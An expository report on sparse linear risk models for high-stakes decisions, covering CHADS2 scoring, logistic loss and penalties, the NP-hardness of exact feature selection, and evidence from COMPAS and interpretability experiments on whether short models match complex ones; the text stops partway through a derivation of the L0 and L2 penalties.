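# Sparse linear models for high-stakes decisions, and what exact L0 optimisation adds

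## What a sparse linear model is

A sparse linear model predicts an outcome, such as a seizure, a loan default or a new arrest, by adding up a few features of a case, each multiplied by a weight. "Sparse" means that most of the features on record have a weight of zero, so they don't affect the prediction and nobody needs to look them up. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2019) cites a model from 1928 that predicted parole violations. Doctors, lenders and courts still use such models, often as a short points table that a person can total without a computer. Older methods choose a good set of features, while some recent solvers find the best set under a stated criterion and prove that no other set beats it. It is not obvious whether that proof is worth having when the prediction affects someone's treatment, credit or liberty.

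### One patient, scored by hand

Take a patient aged 80 with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that lets clots form in the heart and so raises the risk of stroke. The patient has high blood pressure and diabetes, but no heart failure and no earlier stroke. The CHADS2 index, published in 2001, turns this into a number:

| Feature | Points | This patient |
|---|---|---|
| Congestive heart failure | 1 | 0 |
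| Hypertension | 1 | 1 |
| Age 75 or older | 1 | 1 |
| Diabetes | 1 | 1 |
| Earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack | 2 | 0 |
| Total | | 3 |

A second table converts the total into a risk, from 1.9% for a score of 0 to 18.2% for a score of 6. A score of 3 corresponds to 5.9%. That figure comes from *Validation of clinical classification schemes for predicting stroke* (Gage et al., 2001), which followed 1,733 Medicare patients who had no warfarin prescription at hospital discharge. Patients with 3 points had 5.9 strokes per 100 patient-years without antithrombotic therapy (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.3), so the 5.9% is a fairly rough estimate of yearly risk for untreated people.

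No algorithm chose the points. Gage and colleagues merged two existing schemes, and experts decided that an earlier stroke should count double and everything else should count once. (The choice of features did have data behind it: according to the *JCS/JHRS 2020 Guideline on Pharmacotherapy of Cardiac Arrhythmias*, the five factors came out of pooled clinical trials.)

This report uses CHADS2 as an example because it is small enough to memorise, but clinicians now use newer scores. In the United States they estimate yearly risk with a validated score such as CHA2DS2-VASc, an expanded version of CHADS2, according to the American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2023). The 2024 European guideline recommends CHA2DS2-VA instead, which leaves out the patient's sex. In the points table at MDCalc, a website of clinical calculators, age 75 or over now counts 2 points, so the same patient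 scores 4. The guideline recommends anticoagulants from a score of 2 upwards, according to the American College of Cardiology's *2024 ESC Guidelines for Management of Atrial Fibrillation* (2024).

### From points to a formula

Suppose there are $n$ cases and $p$ features, and write $x_{ij}$ for the value of feature $j$ in case $i$. A linear model computes a score

$$s_i = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{i1} + \dots + \beta_p x_{ip},$$

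where the $\beta_j$ are the weights and $\beta_0$, the intercept, is the score of a case whose features are all zero. In CHADS2 every feature is 0 or 1 and the weights are the points.

A score can be any number, whereas a probability has to lie between 0 and 1. Logistic regression bridges the two with the logistic link, which gives the predicted risk

$$r_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s_i}}.$$

Solving for the score gives $\log\frac{r_i}{1-r_i} = s_i$. The fraction $r/(1-r)$ is the odds, so the score is the logarithm of the odds, or log-odds. This makes the weights easy to interpret. Raising feature $j$ by one unit while holding the other features fixed changes the log-odds by $\beta_j$ for every patient, which multiplies the odds by $e^{\beta_j}$.

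CHADS2 comes close to this pattern, although nobody built it as a logistic regression. If we treat its listed rates as probabilities, each extra point adds between 0.37 and 0.44 to the log-odds. A logistic model with an intercept of −3.94 and a weight of 0.4 per point would give the example patient a risk of 6.1%, compared with 5.9% in the table. The same 0.4 adds about one percentage point of risk at the bottom of the scale and more than five at the top. A weight describes how the prediction changes, not necessarily how the patient's risk would change if someone treated the diabetes.

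To fit weights to data one needs a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. For yes-or-no outcomes the usual choice is the logistic loss. Code the outcome $y_i$ as $+1$ if the event happened and $-1$ if it did not, and the loss on case $i$ is

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-y_i s_i}\right).$$

This equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the outcome that occurred. If the model predicts a 5.9% risk of stroke, the loss is 0.06 if the patient has no stroke and 2.83 if the patient has one, so confident mistakes produce large losses. For numerical outcomes, such as a city's crime rate, the usual choice is the squared loss $(y_i - s_i)^2$, with no link function.

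### Ranking and calibration

Two measures of a fitted risk model come up constantly, and they can disagree.

The first is the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the chance that a random positive case (someone who had the stroke) receives a higher score than a random negative one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1 and a random ranking has 0.5. Medical papers usually report it as a c statistic. Gage and colleagues measured 0.82 for CHADS2, against 0.68 and 0.74 for the two schemes it was based on. An AUC depends on the population as well as the model, and 0.82 now looks high. MDCalc puts CHA2DS2-VASc at roughly 0.6 to 0.7 across later cohorts and calls this only slightly better than CHADS2.

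Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If a table lists a risk of 5.9% for a score of 3, then about 5.9 in every 100 patients with that score should have a stroke within the year. Ustun and Rudin summarise calibration by grouping cases with the same score, taking the gap between predicted and observed risk in each group, and averaging the gaps, weighted by group size.

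Doubling every risk in the CHADS2 table would ruin the calibration but leave the AUC unchanged, because the patients would stay in the same order. A model that assigned everyone in the Medicare group the overall rate of 4.4% would be well calibrated on that group but useless for deciding whom to treat. Ustun and Rudin treat calibration as the main goal for a risk score and report AUC beside it, partly to catch trivial models of this kind. Minimising the logistic loss tends to improve both calibration and AUC.

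### Support, penalties and budget

The support of a model is the set of features with non-zero weights. Its size, written $\|\beta\|_0$, is the number of features the model uses. Without some pressure towards sparsity, a fitted model will normally use every feature. Justin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed-Integer Optimization for Responsible Machine Learning*, fitted an ordinary regression to crime data from 1,993 American cities, with 100 features for each city. The model had an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that the model accounts for) of 0.84, but it had 100 weights, too many for a policy maker to read. A model with four features reached an $R^2$ of 0.81.

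There are four standard ways to apply the pressure, or to keep the weights in check:

- The L0 penalty, $\lambda_0\|\beta\|_0$, is a fixed charge for every feature used, whatever the size of its weight.
- The L1 penalty or lasso, $\lambda_1\sum_j|\beta_j|$, is a charge proportional to the absolute size of the weights, which shrinks them and sets some to zero.
- The L2 or ridge penalty, $\lambda_2\sum_j\beta_j^2$, is a charge proportional to the squared weights, which shrinks them but sets none to zero.
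- A sparsity budget $k$ is a hard limit on the number of features used, $\|\beta\|_0 \le k$, and replaces the L0 penalty.

Put the loss together with the first and third of these and the result is the objective that most exact methods minimise:

$$\min_{\beta}\;\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{loss}(y_i, s_i) \;+\; \lambda_0\|\beta\|_0 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_{j=1}^{p}\beta_j^2 .$$

The intercept is usually not penalised. If $\lambda_0$ is 0.01, a feature stays in the best model only if removing it and refitting the other weights would raise the rest of the objective by at least 0.01. Some papers sum the losses and others average them, so a value of $\lambda_0$ from one paper may need to be multiplied or divided by $n$ before it can be used in another. With squared loss, a budget on the number of features and no ridge term, the problem has long been called best subset selection.

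### Why choosing the features is hard

Finding the best weights for a given support is routine. Both losses are convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck at a local minimum that is worse than the global one. Choosing the support is hard because there are about 17.3 trillion ways to pick 10 features out of 100. A computer that fitted a million models a second would need about 200 days to try them all, and about 700 years if it were picking 10 features out of 200.

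A clever method might skip nearly all the combinations of features, but no known method is fast in every case. *Sparse approximate solutions to linear systems* (Natarajan, 1995) studied the task of finding, among all weight vectors whose predictions come within a set distance of the targets, one with the fewest non-zero weights. This task is NP-hard, which means that a method that solved every case in time growing no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size would also give a fast method for a huge family of other problems. Decades of searching have found no such method for those problems.

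One of those other problems is exact cover, which lecture slides from the Institute for Advanced Study present alongside the theorem. Given a collection of three-element subsets of some set, the task is to decide whether some of them can cover every element without overlapping. Suppose the set has 30 elements. Each element becomes a case with target 1, and each subset becomes a feature that equals 1 for its own three elements and 0 for the rest. The model has no intercept, and its total error must be less than 1. Every case then needs a non-zero prediction, and each feature affects only three cases, so the model needs at least ten features. Ten are enough only if their subsets do not overlap, in which case those subsets are an exact cover. Anyone who could always find the smallest accurate model quickly could therefore solve exact cover quickly.

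In *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*, Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues adapted Natarajan's construction to show that the version with an L0 penalty is also NP-hard, and extended the result to models that allow no negative weights.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, however, and a particular dataset may be much easier to solve. Ustun and Rudin solved many real risk-score problems to optimality in minutes. By 2025, according to Justin and colleagues, researchers had reported exact solutions with dozens of features for whole-number risk scores, hundreds for sparse logistic regression, and hundreds of thousands or more for regression with squared loss. The gap between logistic and squared-loss regression matters for high-stakes work, where the outcome is usually a yes or a no.

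### Heuristic and exact selection

Heuristic selection returns a good support without proving that none is better. Stepwise selection, the classic example, starts with no features and repeatedly adds whichever one lowers the loss most. It is fast and often does well, but it can miss two features that are informative only as a pair, because neither lowers the loss much alone. The lasso is also a heuristic for minimising the L0 objective, because the problem it solves exactly is a different one.

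Exact selection returns the best support for a stated objective together with a proof. The proof works by closing in from two sides. Any model that the solver has found gives an upper limit on the best achievable objective, since the best model can be no worse than one already in hand. From the other side, the solver computes a lower bound, a value that it can prove no model goes below, typically by solving an easier version of the problem. If $V$ is the objective of the best model found and $V_{\min}$ is the lower bound, the optimality gap is

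$$\frac{V - V_{\min}}{V}.$$

Suppose the best model so far has an objective of 0.200 and the lower bound is 0.190, a gap of 5%. A better model may exist, but it can lower the objective by at most 0.010. When the gap reaches zero, or falls within a tolerance chosen beforehand, the solver has a certificate of optimality. A large gap does not by itself mean the model is bad, because a solver may find the best model early and spend most of its time raising the lower bound.

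Ustun and Rudin give a practical reason to want the certificate. Suppose a hospital asks for a score with at most five features and small whole-number points, and the resulting model predicts poorly. If the developer used heuristics, nobody can tell whether the problem is the heuristics or the hospital's requirements. A certificate rules out the heuristics, so the developer can relax one requirement, solve again, and see how much it was worsening the predictions. This reasoning seems right for fitting the data, but the certificate covers only the objective as written and the data as collected. If the records are biased, or next year's patients differ from last year's, the best model for that objective can still be a bad one to use.

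### What makes a decision high-stakes

There is no agreed threshold for calling a decision high-stakes, but roughly, it is one where a wrong prediction seriously harms a particular person and the harm is hard to undo. In medicine, Justin and colleagues give the example of suicide prevention, where a model that underestimates risk can exclude the people in most danger from the help meant for them. In credit, a lender who overestimates an applicant's chance of default may refuse a loan that the applicant would have repaid. In criminal justice, courts use predictions of reoffending when they set bail, and an overestimate can keep someone in jail who would not have reoffended.

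In the last two cases, the error leaves no trace in the lender's or the court's data, because a refused applicant can't repay the loan and a detained defendant can't show that they would have stayed out of trouble. Waiting for mistakes to show up is therefore a poor safeguard. Justin and colleagues argue that the people affected, and others with a stake in the decision, should be able to scrutinise a model before it is used.

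## When a few-feature linear model is the right choice

People who build few-feature models for hospitals, courts and lenders usually give four reasons: anyone can check the calculation by hand, wrong inputs are easy to spot, the reasons stated for a prediction are the ones that actually produced it, and the model predicts almost as well as a far more complicated one. Each claim is partly true, and its limits help to decide when such a model is a good idea.

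### Checking the sum and the inputs

The claim that people can calculate the score by hand is the easiest to accept. The patient in the CHADS2 example can add up three points and look up the corresponding risk, 5.9%. Nobody can do that with a random forest, which averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees. But patients can check the score only if the developer publishes the points, and the check shows only that the sum is right.

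A model with fewer inputs leaves less room for data-entry mistakes. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts and parole boards use to estimate the risk of reoffending, needs more than 130 inputs. Rudin (2018) points out in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that if people mistype 1% of the entries, more than half of all COMPAS forms will contain at least one mistake. If the mistakes are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 inputs will contain at least one ($1 - 0.99^{130}$), compared with 4.9% of forms with five inputs.

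This comparison slightly overstates the small model's advantage, because each of its inputs counts for more. If both models have equal weights and scores from 0 to 1, one wrong entry moves the score by up to 1/130 in the large model and up to 1/5 in the small one. Multiplying these by the expected number of mistakes (1.3 and 0.05) gives the same average error for both, at most 1% of the scale. The small model's errors are therefore rarer but larger. If a clerk wrongly ticks "earlier stroke" for the CHADS2 patient, the score rises from 3 to 5, and the estimated risk rises from 6.1% to 12.6% under the logistic approximation in the previous section. But the mistake is more likely to be caught with the small model, since the patient can read five lines and knows whether they have had a stroke.

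In the best-known case of a bad input, a New York parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez after a COMPAS assessment. Rudin cites a newspaper article on the case by the legal scholar Rebecca Wexler as evidence of both wrongful parole denials and typing errors in COMPAS. Wexler's longer account, *Code of Silence* (Washington Monthly, 2017), suggests that the problem in Rodríguez's case was an evaluator's opinion rather than a typing error. New York's version of COMPAS has two inputs about behaviour in prison. One is the prison's own record of rule-breaking, which Rodríguez had worked hard to keep clean. The other is question 19, where the evaluator judges whether the prisoner seems to have a notable discipline problem.

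Proofreading would not have helped Rodríguez, because he needed to know how much that one answer had counted, and the weights were a trade secret. He could have found out from a published points table, but also from a complicated model with public code, by running it again with the answer changed. Rudin distinguishes models that are too complicated for anyone to follow from models that are merely proprietary. She thinks COMPAS is the second kind and would be interpretable if its owner released it. The Rodríguez case is therefore mostly an argument for disclosure, since a secret model with only five features would also have kept him from finding out how much the answer counted.

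### Whether an explanation can stand in for the model

Many developers accept that their model is a black box and build a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin argues against this practice in high-stakes settings. She reasons that if the simpler model matched the black box in every case, people could use it instead. So if the black box is still needed, the explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a person who can't tell when it is wrong has no good reason to trust it or the black box.

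Being wrong 10% of the time does not seem enough to make an explanation untrustworthy, because whoever runs the black box can compare the two outputs in each case and flag any disagreement. A more serious problem is that an explanation can reach the same output as the black box for different reasons, which comparing outputs will not reveal.

Rudin's example is an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica, which fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores with race among the features. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear in its inputs, so a linear model can give race a weight that only compensates for misfitting the effect of age. COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlation with age and criminal history. Telling a defendant that "the model predicts your arrest because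 you are black" would accurately describe the pattern of predictions but might misstate how COMPAS calculates them. Rudin would call such accounts "summaries of predictions" rather than "explanations".

A linear model avoids this gap. Its score is the intercept plus a contribution from each feature, and the contribution of feature $j$ to case $i$ is exactly $\beta_j x_{ij}$. The coefficients also show what would have changed the decision. If an applicant's score falls short of a lender's threshold by $d$, raising feature $j$ by $d/\beta_j$ would bring it up to the threshold. The applicant can work this out for every feature and pick the easiest change.

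Some defenders of black boxes argue that applicants need only this last part. A lender can keep its model secret and still give a counterfactual explanation, such as telling people that they would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Rudin objects that there are usually several such changes, that the useful one is whichever is easiest for the applicant, and that the lender doesn't know which that is. One applicant may find it easier to save money, another to find a better-paid job. This objection is stronger against a lender that offers one counterfactual than against one that offers several.

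Even in a linear model, the "actual reasons" explain only the prediction. One of the apartment-price models discussed below gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms because it already counted bedrooms and bathrooms, which overlap with that total. The weight does not mean that people pay less for an extra room. In a sparse model, when two features carry much the same information, the solver may keep one and drop the other, and a reader may wrongly conclude that the dropped feature is irrelevant. Rudin similarly notes that the weights in recidivism models do not describe what causes crime.

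Rudin's most practical argument is that judges can more easily combine a transparent model with facts that are not in the database. COMPAS does not account for the seriousness of the current offence, so judges have to combine that with the score themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know this. A judge can see from a visible list of features that seriousness is missing, but with a black box can't tell whether adjusting for it corrects an omission or counts it twice.

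Another argument for secrecy is that it stops people from gaming a model. Rudin answers that a well-designed model should reward gaming, since everyone gains if people raise their credit scores by becoming more creditworthy. That is right for features such as unpaid debt, but it works less well for features that only correlate with the outcome. People may be able to change those without changing their risk, and a short public list makes them easier to find.

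### How much accuracy goes missing

Choosing a few-feature linear model sacrifices accuracy only if the alternatives predict better, and the common view is that they do. In Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, Diane Coyle writes that performance and explainability often trade off, particularly in neural networks. Rudin calls the idea that they must trade off a myth, at least for structured data with meaningful features, such as tables with columns for age or number of previous arrests.

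The most quoted evidence comes from predicting recidivism. Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, showed that a linear model with two features came close to matching COMPAS, which has 137. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* gives the two features as age and total number of previous convictions, and adds that the model was close to COMPAS in bias as well as accuracy. Rudin reports a similar result for a short list of if-then rules that uses age, previous offences and, optionally, sex. An exact solver called CORELS found the list in under a minute, and on data from Broward County, Florida, the list's rates of true and false alarms were similar to those of COMPAS.

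These results are damaging for COMPAS, but they don't show that simple models match the best complex ones. Experts designed COMPAS by hand from surveys, and by Rudin's account they used no standard machine-learning algorithm, so its performance is fairly easy to match. The two results also overlap, since Dressel and Farid used the Broward County data too.

A better test compares simple models with strong machine-learning models. Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2015), in *Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction*, did this with SLIM, a method that finds points tables by exact optimisation. They produced a series of tables, from ones that raise few false alarms to ones that miss few reoffenders, because a parole board and a bail court may want different balances between these errors. They found that the tables were "often just as accurate" as the most powerful black-box models.

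Rudin adds two cases from outside criminal justice. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on any fixed version of the data. The large gains came from reading the models to find and repair errors in the data, and the most accurate final models were sparse. In a 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO, entrants had to build a black box to predict defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models predicted defaults equally well.

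But "interpretable" covers much more than few-feature linear models. The FICO entry that Rudin describes was an additive model, which can give each feature its own curve. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020), a recidivism study that tested four interpretable methods against COMPAS and another existing tool, notes that one of the four, the Explainable Boosting Machine, generally isn't sparse and can't be written as a points table. Showing that some interpretable model matches a black box therefore doesn't establish that a five-feature linear model does. The recidivism tables are better evidence for that narrower claim, as is the four-feature crime model from the previous section, whose $R^2$ was three points lower than that of a hundred-feature regression.

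Much of this evidence comes from Rudin and her co-authors, who also built the methods and may be biased towards them. She describes an opposite bias in papers on new algorithms. Reviewers tend to reject papers that report no improvement, she says, so researchers have reason to leave out strong simple baselines or tune them badly. Both biases seem plausible, so independent comparisons are stronger evidence than either side's own.

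In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) trained two kinds of interpretable model and two kinds of black box on two policy problems: finding Portuguese students at risk of failing, and estimating house values in King County, Washington, so that tax assessors know which homes to visit. The interpretable models and the black boxes performed similarly on general measures such as the share of correct predictions. The black boxes did better on precision in the top 25%, the share of true positives among the quarter of cases that a model ranks highest.

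That exception matters a lot because a school with a fixed tutoring budget cares mainly about the top of the list. Suppose a district has 10,000 students and can tutor 2,500. If a black box's precision in the top quarter is two percentage points higher than the linear model's, using it would get tutoring to 50 more students who need help, even if the two models are equally accurate overall. A claim that accuracy is "barely lost" should therefore refer to the measure that the decision depends on.

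These comparisons also date from 2015 to 2022, before the wide use of tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on a very large number of tables and then applied to a new one. A points table that came close to a random forest in 2015 may still fall well short of the best model available now. Anyone choosing a model today should include boosted trees and a tabular foundation model in the comparison.

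### Why noisy outcomes favour short models

There is a theoretical reason to expect simple models in medicine, credit and criminal justice to perform nearly as well as even stronger models. Whether a particular person has a stroke next year depends on much that no record contains. If most of the variation in outcomes is noise given the available data, no method can predict it, and a decent simple model will perform about as well as the best one.

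*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) shows that, under certain assumptions, a large Rashomon set is guaranteed to contain a simpler model. The Rashomon set consists of all models of a given kind whose loss is within a fixed margin of the best, and the Rashomon ratio measures its size as a fraction of all models of that kind. Intuitively, a large and varied set of good models has a fair chance of including one that is close to a simple model.

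Semenova and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, then asked why the ratio should be large in the first place. Their answer has four steps:

1. Noise in the outcomes makes the loss vary more from one sample of data to another.
2. A flexible model fits the accidents of its own sample, so it does worse on new cases than on the cases it learned from.
3. The analyst notices this, usually by testing on held-out data, and switches to a simpler kind of model or a stronger penalty.
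4. Among these simpler models, a larger fraction come close to the best, so the Rashomon ratio is high and an even simpler good model may exist.

The third step is a human decision, which makes this partly a theory about what sensible analysts do.

A small calculation shows the trade. Suppose the outcome is a linear function of $p$ features plus noise with variance $\tau^2$. Ordinary least squares has to estimate every weight from noisy data, and this adds about $\tau^2 p/n$ to the expected squared error of its predictions. A model with only $k$ features pays $\tau^2 k/n$ but loses whatever the dropped features contributed, say $b$. The short model predicts better when

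$$b < \frac{\tau^2 (p-k)}{n}.$$

With 1,000 cases and 100 features, a least-squares model that uses every feature predicts better than one that uses only five if the other 95 contribute more than 9.5% of the noise variance. With 100,000 cases, the threshold falls to 0.095%. The calculation assumes that the five features were fixed beforehand, since choosing them from the same data adds error. It also assumes that the larger model is fitted by plain least squares, whereas a well-tuned complex model would have lower variance. Still, it suggests that the case for short models is strongest with noisy outcomes and modest samples, and much weaker for a national insurer with millions of records.

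Noise in the features has a related effect, which Semenova and colleagues prove for ridge regression. Add independent noise $\varepsilon_{ij}$ with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ to every feature, and average the squared loss over that noise:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(y_i - s_i - \textstyle\sum_j \beta_j\varepsilon_{ij}\big)^2\Big] = (y_i - s_i)^2 + \sigma^2\sum_j\beta_j^2.$$

The extra term is an L2 penalty with $\lambda_2 = \sigma^2$, so measurement noise discourages large weights. This narrows the range of useful models and raises the Rashomon ratio.

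None of this guarantees that a given dataset has a good five-feature model. The theorems carry assumptions, and Semenova, Rudin and Parr warn that a badly chosen parameterisation can make the ratio look smaller than it is. They instead suggest looking for a simple model when many different algorithms perform about equally well on a dataset, since a large Rashomon set may be the reason.

In contrast, Agarwal's *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning* gives a theoretical result that, in a formal framework for simple classifiers, every simple classifier has a more complex replacement that is strictly better in both accuracy and fairness. CHADS2 illustrates how this might happen. It gives the same age points to a patient of 50 and a patient of 74, and a model that distinguished between them could serve both better. The two results are compatible, because the better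 classifier may be only slightly better, and it may be impossible to find with the available data. Agarwal's result is still a reason not to assume that a simple model is fair, since whoever picks the five features also decides which differences between people the model will ignore.

### What people do with a visible model

Unaided human judgement is the natural baseline for a few-feature model. In the Dressel and Farid study, 462 people without special training read seven facts about each defendant and predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS did, according to Popular Science's *Courts use algorithms to help determine sentencing*. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment under similar conditions and got nearly the same result. They then varied the conditions, including whether people received feedback on their accuracy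 and how common reoffending was, and concluded that algorithms can outperform people. Judges in real courts get little prompt feedback, so courts would probably gain something from using a formula.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance, on whether people use a formula better when they can see how it works. The 3,800 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. The simplest version added $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracted $260,000. Another version kept those weights and added six more features.

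Participants saw a model with either two or eight features, and its weights were either visible or hidden. Every participant saw all eight facts about each apartment, and on the ordinary apartments in the test, both models gave the same prediction after rounding. Any difference in behaviour on those apartments must therefore come from how the model was presented.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction, then gave their own estimate of the price. A fifth group had no model. The version published in 2021 gives these averages for the ten ordinary apartments:

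| What participants saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance between own estimate and the model's | Error in own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, weights visible | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Eight features, weights visible | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Two features, weights hidden | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Eight features, weights hidden | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
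| No model | | | $331,000 |

People simulated the visible two-feature model with errors 36% to 49% smaller than for the other models. This supports the claim about hand calculation only for very short models, because people who saw eight weights did worse than people who saw none.

Understanding the model did not lead people to follow it more closely. The average distance between people's estimates and the model's differed by only $4,000 between the group that saw a two-feature model's weights and the group that used an eight-feature model with hidden weights, in an experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference. If anything, showing the weights moved people's estimates slightly further from the model's, by about $12,000 on average. Following the model more closely would have helped, because its errors on these apartments were smaller than the participants'. Having any model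 cut errors by around 30%, while the choice of display changed them by at most $16,000, or roughly 1% of the average price.

The results on catching mistakes surprised the researchers. The last two apartments in their study were unusual, and the model overpriced both. One, a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, sold for $649,000 against a prediction of $1.19 million. Participants who saw the weights made larger errors on it than participants who did not, and those with no model did best. The other was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet, which the model priced at $1.5 million. Average estimates ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million across the four groups, and participants who saw the weights stayed significantly closer to the model's price.

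A second experiment divided all prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused people, and 750 new participants behaved in much the same way. A third, with 1,000 participants, changed the order of events. People estimated all twelve prices before they saw any model, and then revised. This allowed the researchers to compute the weight of advice,

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|},$$

where $u_1$ is the first estimate, $u_2$ the revised one and $m$ the model's prediction. A value of 1 means that the person adopted the model's figure, and 0.5 means that they split the difference. Again there was no significant difference between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one. But this time visible weights did not make people worse at catching the model's mistakes.

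Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggested two explanations. People who had already priced an apartment themselves might have looked at it properly before a display full of numbers could distract them. Or people in the earlier experiments might have been anchoring, which means staying near a number they had just seen, because those who could simulate the model well had its inflated price on the screen as their own guess.

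The fourth experiment, with 800 participants, removed the guessing step so that people's guesses could not anchor their prices. Half of the participants saw a warning whenever an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights priced the three-bathroom apartment at $1.43 million on average, compared with $1.32 million for people who did not. With the warning, both groups averaged $1.27 million. The results were similar for an even stranger apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. This fits the idea that the weights draw attention away from the apartment itself, though the experiment measured only prices, not where people looked.

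Anyone deploying a points table can easily add the same warning. Five yes-or-no features have only 32 possible combinations, so software can count how many past cases share the current patient's combination and flag it if it's rare. This check will miss a patient who is unusual in a way the model doesn't record, which is a good reason to ask the doctor for an estimate first, as in the third experiment.

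The same study also gives some support for transparency. The researchers found the trap apartments by reading the model's weights. The model adds $350,000 for every bathroom, whatever the size of the apartment, which is an obvious weakness once one sees it. In a pilot, people who had seen the two-feature model also began to make first estimates closer to its predictions, apparently because they had learned the rule. Visible weights therefore seem to help an auditor with time to look for problems more than a user judging a single case.

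Other experiments found similar results. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) asked 796 people to pick the more accurate of two models of Airbnb prices. One model was trained on New York listings and the other on Los Angeles listings, and both predicted New York prices. People who saw the real weights of a ridge model chose correctly 50.9% of the time, compared with 54.2% for those who saw lasso weights and 54.8% for those who saw random weights as a placebo. People who saw explanations from SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the features, chose correctly 61.6% of the time. The number of features shown had no detectable effect.

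Bell and colleagues tested understanding more directly. They asked participants to predict a model's output and name the feature that mattered most for it. Participants did no better with interpretable models than with black boxes. When shown a decision tree, they often named the feature at the top, whether or not it was the most important, despite detailed instructions.

These results weaken the idea that simple models are self-explanatory, but they have limits. The participants in the apartment and Airbnb experiments were laypeople who worked briefly with prices they had no stake in. A cardiologist who has used the same six-line score for years may be better at spotting an odd case, or may have stopped looking. The experiments also tested whether people notice a bad model or a bad prediction, but not whether defendants reading their own forms notice a false entry, which is where the case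 for short models looks strongest.

### Choosing for a given decision

A few-feature model needs columns that mean something by themselves, so the type of data often settles whether to use one. No five pixels in an image identify a tumour, and Rudin accepts that sparsity makes no sense at the pixel level. Sound and raw sensor readings have the same problem. Sometimes a person or another program can first turn the signal into named features. The seizure score later in this report, for example, uses patterns that a clinician has read from a brain recording. The points table then shows how those patterns produce the score, but not how they were identified in the recording.

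Strong interactions between features are harder to see. A linear model adds up the effects of its features, so it can't represent an effect that depends on a combination unless someone supplies that combination as a feature. Suppose there were only two blood types, equally common in donors and patients, and a transfusion failed exactly when the types differed. A linear model using only the donor's type and the patient's type would have an AUC of 0.5 whatever its weights. With an added feature for "types differ", it could predict every outcome correctly. The apartment model failed for a milder version of the same reason, and a feature for having more bathrooms than bedrooms would probably have removed much of its error.

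When a table's columns are meaningful, it is sensible to fit both a sparse linear model and a more complex one, then compare them on new cases. Although Rudin opposes black boxes, she recommends using them to find out what level of performance is possible. The comparison should include a margin of error and use the measure that the decision depends on, such as precision among the people who will get tutoring. If the complex model is clearly better, the next step is to try better features, such as an interaction, a threshold on age or a ratio. An exact solver helps here because its certificate rules out a poor search as the cause of the gap.

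If the interpretable model still performs worse, someone has to decide whether to accept the loss. Rudin suggests a rule that no one should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well, and a weaker one that sellers of black boxes must report how well interpretable methods do. Neither rule covers the case where the black box is somewhat better. The right choice then depends on how people will use the interpretable model. There is a good case for accepting a small loss when the person affected can check the inputs and contest them, when a judge or doctor must add facts that the database lacks, or when staff have to work out the score without a computer. A legal duty to give reasons may force the choice anyway. The case is poor when nobody will look at the weights, or when the extra errors would lead to deaths and no one can find features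 to prevent them. Publishing a complex model's code and testing it heavily may then protect people better than a points table would.

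## Setting the L0 and L2 penalties

Someone building a few-feature model has to choose how heavily to penalise each included feature ($\lambda_0$) and how strongly to shrink the weights ($\lambda_2$). An exact solver finds the best support for the penalties the user sets, so badly chosen penalties can produce a model that is provably optimal but predicts poorly.

### What each penalty does to a weight

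The effects are easiest to see when the features are uncorrelated, because each weight can then be worked out separately. Scale every feature to have mean zero and unit length ($\sum_i x_{ij}^2 = 1$), centre the outcome too, and use half the squared error, summed over cases, as the loss. Let $c = \sum_i x_{ij} y_i$ be the correlation between feature $j$ and the outcome. (It can exceed 1, because the outcome keeps its own scale.) The part of the objective that depends on this feature's weight $\beta$ is

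$$\tfrac12(\beta - c)^2 + \lambda_2\beta^2 + \lambda_0\,[\beta \neq 0],$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the weight is non-zero and 0 otherwise. A weight of zero gives $c^2/2$. For a non-zero weight, setting the derivative $\beta - c + 2\lambda_2\beta$ to zero gives $\beta = c/(1+2\lambda_2)$, and the expression becomes

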